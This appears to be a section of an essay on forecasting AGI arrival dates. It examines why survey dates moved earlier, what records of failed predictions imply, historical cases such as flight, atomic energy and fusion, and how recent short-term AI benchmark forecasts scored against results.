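Under the three simple priors compared earlier, the expected date of AGI moves later with each year that passes without it. So when a forecast date moves earlier, something other than elapsed time must have caused the change, such as news about AI, a change of mood or a different set of respondents.

Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022, the expected wait for HLMI fell by eight years. Six years had passed, so the expected date moved only two years earlier. In the same period, language models went from producing barely coherent paragraphs to writing passable essays. The date then moved twelve years earlier over the next fourteen months, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. In all, the expected wait fell by 27 years while about eight years passed.

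The obvious explanation for the sudden change is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, between the second survey and the third. But researchers could already have read about similar models, and many had used them, so some of the change was probably a late reaction to evidence they already had. The sample also changed. AI Impacts notes that the 2023 respondents came from six publication venues, up from two in 2022. The wider sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the questions were mostly identical and the forecast date moved earlier again in 2024 with the same number of venues.

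Forecasters who have taken full account of what they know should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If a researcher expects next year's news to raise her probability of HLMI by 2050, she should raise it today. The forecast date has now moved earlier in three surveys in a row, which might mean that researchers keep reacting too slowly. But three moves are not many, and if each had an even chance of going either way, all three would go earlier one time in eight.

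It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the trend that the next survey will give a date in the 2030s, although it may. The size of the revisions is more informative than the trend. Researchers gave an average date of 2059 in the summer of 2022, and by October 2023 the average had moved twelve years earlier. Only a very wide range around 2059 would have allowed for that change. Such a large revision in little more than a year suggests that the date depended heavily on a few recent impressions, and we have no strong reason to think that 2042 is much more stable.

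A revised forecast is not necessarily more accurate, and nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet. Shorter-term forecasts offer some evidence because they can be checked sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress over the past 18 months. But being right about the next year may be only weak evidence of being right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

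## What a record of failed predictions supports

Many people dismiss current forecasts of AGI without asking how anyone arrived at them. Their reason is the record of earlier forecasts, and they argue from a base rate:

1. Earlier forecasts that AGI was near have failed.
2. Today's forecasts that AGI is near resemble them.
3. Today's forecasts will therefore probably fail.

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, disputed the first premise of a version of this argument in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Relying on Muehlhauser's study, which Open Philanthropy had produced, he accepted that expectations were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but denied that there had been many separate waves of such forecasts since.

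The history mostly supports Karnofsky. Even in 1972, about three-quarters of the computer scientists Michie surveyed expected human-level machine intelligence to take more than 20 years. But two of the dates Musk predicted have passed since Karnofsky wrote. The first premise is true of some founders of the field, some futurists and some heads of companies, a much smaller group than "the experts".

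### A record that cannot contain a success

No forecast of AGI's arrival can come true until AGI exists, so the record so far contains no successes. A builder's record, by contrast, includes the kitchens he finished on time as well as the late ones.

Suppose a forecaster has said "AGI will exist within 20 years" every year since 1956 and will keep saying it until AGI arrives. By the end of 2025, the deadlines for her first 50 forecasts (1956 to 2005) had passed, and all 50 had failed. The table compares that record with what her final record would be for three possible arrival dates.

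| AGI arrives in | Failed by the end of 2025 | Failed in the end | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50 of 50 | 54 | 20 |
| 2100 | 50 of 50 | 124 | 20 |
| 2300 | 50 of 50 | 324 | 20 |

Her record today is the same in every row, so the likelihood ratio between any two of these dates is 1. If AGI arrives in 2030, every prediction she has made since 2010 will turn out to be correct, even though none has come true yet.

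The number 50 is also misleading. All 50 forecasts failed because AGI did not exist at the end of 2025, so they don't test a forecaster 50 separate times, as forecasts about 50 unrelated inventions would. The record gives no more evidence about when AGI will arrive than that one fact does. Davidson estimated that the failure to build AGI so far should hardly lower the forecast of anyone who didn't expect it quickly in the first place.

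A sceptic who said "not within 20 years" every year would have been right 50 times out of 50. He would keep being right until 20 years before AGI arrived, then be wrong every year until it did. His perfect record is therefore no better as evidence of when AGI will arrive than the poor record of an optimist who said "within 20 years" every year.

### Ignoring a forecast is different from reversing it

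The right response to a forecaster like this is to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. We start with the odds that AGI is near, based on everything else we know, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of her forecast.

Suppose our other evidence gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, which is odds of 3:7. A forecaster who always says "within 20 years" is certain to say it whether or not AGI will arrive by then, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The prediction therefore leaves the odds at 3:7.

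A forecast that AGI is near could lower our estimate of that probability only if the forecaster were more likely to say "near" when AGI was far away than when it was close. Nobody has shown that AGI forecasters are unreliable in this way. If they would say "near" regardless, we should look for other evidence rather than conclude that AGI is far away.

Failed forecasts can still lower the estimate of someone who used to trust them. Suppose we expected the forecaster to say "near" 80 per cent of the time if AGI was near and 40 per cent of the time if it was not. Her forecast would have doubled our odds from 3:7 to 6:7, raising our estimate from 30 to 46 per cent. When we discover that she says the same thing every year, we should return to 30 per cent, the figure our other evidence supports. People who conclude from the record that AGI is a century away need another reason to go lower than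 that.

### When the evidence was similar too

The argument from failed predictions is much better if it is about the evidence the forecasters relied on instead of the forecasters themselves. Simon and Minsky were confident because they had watched machines improve quickly at tasks that seemed to require intelligence. AGI did not follow within twenty years. If experts now are equally confident for similar reasons, the earlier failure shows that those reasons are weak.

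Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. She thinks a decade of rapid success on hard-looking tasks would have a 60 per cent chance if AGI is that near, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Such a decade should then raise her estimate from 10 to 40 per cent.

By 2025 she can check the second of those percentages, because AGI did not arrive within 20 years of any of the five decades from 1956 to 2005. If she judges that two of those decades brought rapid success of this kind, the figure should have been about 40 per cent instead of 10. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 1.5, so another decade of rapid success should raise a 10 per cent estimate of AGI within 20 years only to about 14 per cent.

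So the evidence is much weaker support for AGI, but it isn't evidence against it. The two-in-five figure is very rough because it comes from five decades of one field's history, and it applies only to evidence that really is similar.

### Whether today's evidence is different in kind

Anyone who expects AGI soon can say that this time is different, as Simon could have said in 1957. The claim has some merit if they can point to a feature that was missing in the earlier cases and whose absence helps explain why those predictions failed.

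Rapid progress is not a new reason to expect human-level AI soon, because Minsky cited it in 1961. Heavy investment is not new either, since the AI industry was already worth billions of dollars in 1988. Karnofsky argues more convincingly that, because research and computing power are growing so fast, the next few decades may contain a large share of all the work ever done on AI.

Breadth is a stronger candidate for a difference that matters between early AI and today's. The founders wrote separate programs for proving theorems, playing checkers and designing motors, and researchers failed when they tried to apply methods that worked on small, simplified problems to real ones. A single language model can now translate, write programs and do mathematics outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues rely on this breadth when they argue that AGI already exists. Computing power has changed as well.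 Early machines had far too little by any later estimate of what the brain does, but a shortage of computing power can no longer be the obvious explanation if AGI still fails to appear.

Others accept that today's systems are new but think they are the wrong kind of system for matching human intelligence. Brooks compares them to aeroplanes, which can't reach the moon. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose views Fisher and Severini describe, distinguished between easy tasks for AI and hard ones, where nobody has good information about the best outcome. He argued that on hard tasks a system has to learn from what people do, so it will not do better than they do. Recent successes in mathematics don't refute his argument, because people and computers can check a proof.

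Today's evidence seems to differ from the evidence of 1960 in important ways, which makes the old failed predictions less relevant. But because this kind of evidence is new, we have no record of how often AGI follows it.

### Choosing the past cases

The second premise, that today's forecasts resemble the old ones, also depends on the choice of reference class. Two people can get opposite base rates from the same economy by starting at different dates. In Karnofsky's example, the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden jump caused by AI look very unlikely. Over the whole of economic history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend has growth becoming explosive between 2043 and 2065, though Karnofsky warns against relying much on it.

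The usual reference classes for AGI can't tell us how often technologies succeed, because the outcome determines what gets included. Failed forecasts of AGI contain no successes, for the reason given above. A list of famous inventions contains only successes, because people add inventions after they arrive (Davidson had to lower his estimate for this reason). A list of technologies we are still waiting for contains no successes either. A fair class would include every ambition that serious researchers held in, say, 1900, whatever became of it, but nobody has compiled one. Single cases can therefore show what may happen to a technology with a record of failed predictions, but not how often it happens.

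### Powered flight

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that even the people closest to a breakthrough often think it is decades away. His first example is Wilbur Wright, who supposedly told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, though the brothers flew in 1903.

Wilbur Wright did predict that human flight was far off, but his exact words are uncertain. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* quotes him confessing to a prediction of fifty years, but gives no source. In his own account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he recalled predicting that men would fly one day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives both the "lifetime" and the "thousand years" versions.

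Wilbur made the prediction after a discouraging summer. The brothers' glider had broken the distance record, but it produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they suspected the published figures they had relied on were wrong. He wrote that they compared "the progress made and the distance yet to go" and considered their experiments a failure. He had misjudged the remaining distance at least partly because the published figures were bad.

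In 1901, the base-rate argument against human flight was very strong, because anyone who expected every attempt to fail would have been right for centuries. Wilbur Wright said in a 1909 legal deposition, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility".

Yudkowsky concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He argues that to someone who can't see how to do a thing, it feels the same whether it is near or decades away. If so, an expert's failure to see a path to AGI is weak evidence that it is far away and no evidence that it is near.

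### Atomic energy

His second example is Enrico Fermi, who oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the version in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi's first response to the idea is "Nuts!". When his colleague Isidor Rabi presses him, he calls it a remote possibility and puts it at 10 per cent.

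In Szilard's account, Fermi gave a 10 per cent chance that uranium would give off neutrons when it split, which would make a chain reaction possible. He was guessing at an unmeasured fact of physics, not forecasting how long anything would take. Szilard and a colleague detected the neutrons on 3 March 1939, Fermi found them in a separate experiment, and by the summer the two men had been testing whether uranium and water could sustain a reaction. One event happening after Fermi gave it a 10 per cent chance does not show that he was overconfident. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said useful power from fission was fifty years away, but admits that he did not keep the citation. We shouldn't count that prediction until someone finds the source.

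The longer history of atomic energy is better evidence. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes four decades of hopes before 1939. In 1900 a chemist asked whether radium would light bicycle lamps. A few years later the press claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world, and in 1922 the physicist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could take an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. Nobody built anything of the kind.

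In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called talk of using atomic energy "moonshine". His statement was correct as he qualified it, "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", but people who quote him usually omit those words. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* lists Rabi, Niels Bohr, Robert Millikan and Albert Einstein among those who agreed with him. Even Leo Szilard, who had patented the chain reaction, wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw his patent because he could not make it work. Within weeks he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium.

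Most of the early hopes for atomic energy had no date attached, so they were not strictly failed forecasts. But someone who judged atomic energy by its record at the end of 1938 would have expected little from it, and the first chain reaction came four years later. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 still thought the next generation would have to build any weapon. One discovery had removed the main obstacle, and nothing in the record could have shown that it was coming. The case is a good guide to AGI only if AGI also depends on one or two discoveries. If AGI needs many separate advances, people should see more of them coming.

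### Fusion power

Fusion is the usual example on the other side. In 1968 the physicist David J. Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might supply the grid 20 to 30 years after that. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints the prediction, which implied a date between 1993 and 2003 if development began on time.

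Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far away fusion was, and fitted a curve to the predicted waits for a first power plant. Adding each wait to the year of the prediction gives the date by which researchers expected a plant.

| Year | Expected wait for a first plant | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
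| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

If the curve is right, the predicted wait for fusion grew, then held steady, and has recently shrunk by about a year every year, as expected when forecasters keep predicting the same date. That contradicts the joke that fusion is always thirty years away.

The data are poor, though. For a first plant, the curve before 2000 depends on a single publication from 1989. A straight line through the same points falls by only 2.5 years a decade, which could easily be due to chance. About a dozen of the 45 publications only repeat the joke, and Takeda and colleagues counted each repetition as a forecast. One writer mentioned the idea that fusion is always fifty years away in order to dispel it, and they recorded him as predicting fusion in fifty years. Most of these entries are in their separate figures for commercial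 plants, so those figures are even less reliable.

A contributor to Physics Today with sixty years in the field remembers instead that the promised wait always matched the age of the research. After ten years of work it was ten years, after twenty it was twenty, and now it may be more than fifty. The expected wait grows in the same way under the Pareto prior. He adds that people used to tell the thirty-year joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

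Not every fusion forecast has been badly wrong. In 2010 Danny Hillis, a former student at MIT's AI laboratory, predicted a breakthrough in fusion by the end of 2020. The Long Now Foundation reports that it came two years late, in December 2022, when a fusion experiment at an American laboratory released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. The experiment was still far from a working power station.

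It also matters why the forecasts failed. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, says the optimistic dates depended on adequate and steady funding, which governments never provided. Moravec's early dates for AI failed partly for the same reason, but AI companies are not short of money now. Takeda gives another explanation in the same article, and it may well apply to AGI. He says a fusion plant needs magnets, materials, fuel and maintenance to work together under extreme conditions, and solving the problems with one doesn't solve the problems with the others.

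### Who gains from a bold date

Takeda told Gizmodo that he is also a co-founder of a fusion company, and his paper reports that three out of four fusion companies expect to generate power in the 2030s. Founders of AI companies, like founders of fusion companies, have an interest in predicting a date near enough to attract investors, which is a good reason to discount their predictions.

Bayes' rule again shows that the discount has a limit. Suppose the head of a company had a 90 per cent chance of announcing that AGI is near if it was, and a 75 per cent chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the announcement should raise an estimate of 30 per cent to about 34. The incentive to say "soon" makes the announcement very weak evidence that AGI is near, but not evidence against it. A statement from the same person that AGI was a long way off would be much stronger evidence.

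Some people gain from sounding cautious. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very distant. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named a large improvement on a test of ambiguous pronouns, and a surprising advance on that test followed within months. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had been trying to dampen hype and had no model of future progress. The account relies on his memory of a single panel, but his question is fair to ask anyone who is sure that AGI is far away.

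Bold predictions can also affect when AGI arrives. Fisher and Severini point out that people who believe AGI is inevitable have a strong motive to build it first. If enough powerful companies and governments believe this, they will spend more and AGI may arrive sooner.

### Two readings of technological history

How much weight people give to past failed predictions depends partly on their beliefs about technological change in general. According to Fisher and Severini, people disagree about how far back to look when making predictions, and about whether innovations will come faster than the obstacles to further progress, keep pace with them or fall behind.

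Someone who expects innovation to accelerate will say that the failures of 1960 to 2000 come from a period of slower progress. A person who expects obstacles to outweigh innovation will reply that the easy discoveries came first, and can cite an estimate in Fisher and Severini that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But AI progress could still speed up despite such a decline. If the number of AI researchers grew by 11 per cent a year, as Davidson estimated, it would almost quadruple in 13 years, and the field would make nearly twice as much progress a year.

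Forecasters who expect growth to accelerate and those who expect it to level off have both made inaccurate predictions. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal production to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth always levels off, calculated in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent, though he made only modest claims for the figure. American use has since reached about 92 per cent.

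Fisher and Severini conclude that people who think AGI is on the horizon have the heavier burden of argument. They have to show that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that history follows a stable long-run pattern, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Karnofsky thinks the history of AI hype gives no reason to impose a heavy burden on well-researched forecasts.

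The disagreement is partly about how strong a claim is being made. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2040 has to defend everything on Fisher and Severini's list. Someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance needs only to hold that the first condition may well be true and that progress could continue for another fourteen years. Someone who gives it almost no chance by then also has to defend that estimate, and past failed forecasts are not enough to justify it.

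## Recent forecasts scored against results

A forecast of next year's best AI score on a test can be marked right, too low or too high once the year ends, whereas a forecast of AGI can't be confirmed until AGI exists. Since 2021, several groups have collected these short-term forecasts, often offering prize money for accuracy, and many of the deadlines have passed.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

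In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the tests are MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether systems can recognise pictures altered to fool them and what happens in short videos.

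The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. Each question had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years, with more for the later ones. Professional forecasters usually earn money under a proper scoring rule, which pays them most, on average, for stating the probabilities they believe. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, if she says 70 per cent, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

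Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| Short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |

The forecasters had given probabilities for a range of scores, and the results on both MATH and MMLU fell at the far upper end of those ranges. They had not expected a score of just over 50 per cent on MATH until 2025. Even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, because the best system in 2021 scored 6.9 per cent. He thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. At least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what machines could do.

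Luck partly explains the size of the miss on MATH. Researchers published the new result on 30 June, the day of the deadline. If they had published it a day later, the best score at the deadline would still have been about 7 per cent, and the forecast would have been too high.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this might have mattered for MMLU, but he was 90 per cent sure that the MATH result would have been above his range anyway. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. That group gave about a one in four chance to a score above 50.3 per cent by 2026, so the limit can't explain the surprise.

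A reader suggested that the record of other new tests would be a better starting point. On one of them, scores rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its introduction. A low first score may mean only that few people have tried the test yet, which is a good reason to forecast a wide range.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reported that his forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his range, and slightly too low for MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. He ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about equal, and Hypermind's forecasters last. The ranking is based on two tests and he was ranking himself, but it suggests that people can learn quickly from a large error.

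### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments. The organisers could not wait for the answers to questions about the distant future, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

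By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the AI progress that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension, and the domain experts are participants forecasting in their own field.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
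| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school pupils, in July 2025. The experts had thought this very unlikely, but almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had, so the result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. The four surprises are not independent, because all came from the same rapid improvement in language models.

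The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Both were much too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

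Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. The comparison favors the simple methods because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. It does not show that extending a trend could have predicted the Olympiad result.

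### Forecasts for 2025 and tests that changed

Another survey asked 421 people to predict the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, a score of 1 matches a human expert.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
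| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, which is much better than in 2022. These forecasters had seen three more years of rapid progress. They were also an unusual group, since most had heard of the survey through a website about AI and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well AI researchers in general would have done.

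The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel was less successful on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Its median forecast was 14 per cent, but the best score was 33 per cent. The panel's forecast of the 80 per cent time horizon (the length of task that a system completes four times out of five) for the end of 2026 cannot be scored yet.

A gap such as the one between 14 and 33 per cent measures a forecaster's error only if the test has stayed the same. The organisers of programming tests often add new problems, partly because the old ones may have been in a model's training data. Suppose a system solves 14 out of 100 problems. If the organisers replace 30 of the problems it fails, and it solves 19 of the new ones, its score rises to 33 per cent although the system hasn't changed. Harder replacements could hide real progress. A fair comparison needs the old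 and new systems' scores on the same problems.

The rules of a test can matter as much as its problems when scoring a forecast. The best score on MATH at the deadline in June 2023 was 69.6 per cent. Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code reached 84.3 per cent. Readers of *AI forecasting two years in* disagreed about whether such a score should count, because the test's makers had meant it to be done without a calculator. A forecast of 80 per cent for a later date could therefore turn out too low or too high, depending on whether such scores count.

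The tests can also contain mistakes. Epoch AI was puzzled that no system had come closer to 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It reported that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A system that solved everything correctly might therefore have scored only about 84 per cent. The forecasters who predicted 88 per cent may have judged the systems' ability well without allowing for the faulty checks. Even the near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was for a version that Epoch AI has since corrected, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

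### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 a group including Lifland published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within about three years. The group graded the first year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that, across all the measurable predictions, progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Events that the scenario places 24 months after its start would happen after 37 months at the lower rate and 32 at the higher.

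That calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario depends on AI making AI research ever faster. The AI Futures Project found this effect, which it calls uplift, especially hard to measure. When it wrote the scenario, it had not seen a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It now thinks that uplift in late 2025 was only about as large as it had believed it to be at the beginning of the year. Some of the shortfall therefore came from a wrong starting point, and the project argues that the grade may be too harsh. AI companies' revenue, however, grew faster than in the scenario.

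*AI 2027* also described faster progress than its authors' own central forecast. In April 2025, their rough median date for an AI system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company was 2028. A grade below 100 per cent is therefore less of a failure for them than for someone who expected the scenario to happen on schedule.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a review posted by jessicata, graded public statements one at a time and found that most of the collected predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress. One person had forecast a score of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, but the best score she found was 37.2 per cent. Another had said that a single AI product would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Her own prediction underestimated progress, because models solved a word puzzle of a kind she had expected them to fail.

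Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months was more ambiguous. jessicata judged it false in the sense that matters, while a reader pointed out that Amodei had not made clear what he was counting. Even at his own company, AI seems to have reached that share later than he predicted. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, eight months after the deadline.

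Some predictions for 2026 can also be checked. Peter Wildeford, a successful forecaster, thought it very likely that a data centre of at least one gigawatt would be fully operational by the middle of the year. In September, Epoch AI listed the largest at about 946 megawatts, so he was slightly too early. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by then. METR estimated that a model released in February could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, so he was right if a 50 per cent success rate is enough.

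As jessicata notes, her collection has the usual bias towards people who expect striking progress. Self-grading can introduce a different bias. The State of AI Report (2026) graded its own ten predictions from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and warned readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. These totals measure calibration only if the forecasters also said how confident they were.

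Grades for longer forecasts depend even more on judgement. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. Rating a prediction as on track is itself a forecast, so those three grades could still change.

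### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates for self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concluded that they had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He also keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of the deadlines had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those predictions had come true.

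In his latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates, leaving 19 open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

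Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes them easy to get right. He said that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent, so he was correct, but a prediction of "not before 2100" would have been correct too. Such predictions can show that other people's forecasts were too early, but not that Brooks knew when something would happen.

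He took more risk when he gave both an earliest and a latest date. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models fit that description, although he did not foresee what it would be. He also expected people to be using a conversational system with a long-term memory by 2025, which he now says was too optimistic.

Brooks's grading of driverless taxis is more debatable. He had predicted that no major American city would have a service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he thought that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he did not count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he predicted but fall short of what companies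 promised. The distinction has some basis, since remote staff make the service more expensive to run. Still, a passenger who has ridden across the city with nobody at the wheel could fairly say that his date was about seven years too late.

### Are tests beaten early and products delivered late?

These results suggest that forecasters underestimate how fast test scores will rise and expect practical uses earlier than they arrive. Comparing Steinhardt's contest with Brooks's list can't establish this, because Steinhardt's forecasters could earn money for accuracy, while the executives on Brooks's list had products to sell. A fair test has to compare both kinds of forecast from the same people.

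Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, compared Metaculus users' forecasts on 69 questions with the results. If forecasts are well calibrated, the results should fall evenly across the forecast ranges, with about as many in the lowest tenth as in the highest. The 69 results did so overall, but when Prieto separated the questions by subject, he found errors that had cancelled out in the total. Forecasters had expected too little progress on tests and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

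This is good evidence that forecasters underestimated test scores, at least up to early 2023, but weaker evidence about practical uses. Prieto pointed out that some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in a few months depends on conference dates. His economic questions, such as the market value of technology companies, were more relevant to practical uses. Forecasts on those were slightly too high, by an amount that could be due to chance.

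The survey on 2025 fits the pattern even less well. Its participants did not consistently underestimate test scores, and they badly underestimated how much people would pay for AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They did overestimate public concern. Their median forecast was that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

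No single rule seems to fit all forecasts of deployment. Forecasts about machines that work in streets, homes and factories have mostly been too early, and the tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture erred in the same direction. Forecasts of software sales were too low, and software can reach millions of customers without anyone building a vehicle or a factory. Forecasts of test results were clearly too low in 2022, but since then they have erred in both directions, depending on the test and the forecaster.

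### From test scores to the date of AGI

Scoring forecasts after one to four years can show whether a forecaster's ranges are wide enough and whether she tends to err in one direction. If her date for AGI depends on how fast test scores will rise, she should use that record to correct the date, though she can't simply adjust it by the same proportion. Systems reached the MATH score expected in 2025 about three years early, but that doesn't justify cutting a forty-year wait for AGI to ten years.

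Skill on short-term questions also may not carry over to long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between tournament forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks to humanity. Some long-term forecasts were also inconsistent. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median chance of 15 per cent that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070, but only 5 per cent that it would do so by 2100. The chance by 2100 cannot be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

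People can also agree about what test scores will be and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about whether higher scores mean AGI is closer, so both could forecast every score correctly for four years and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

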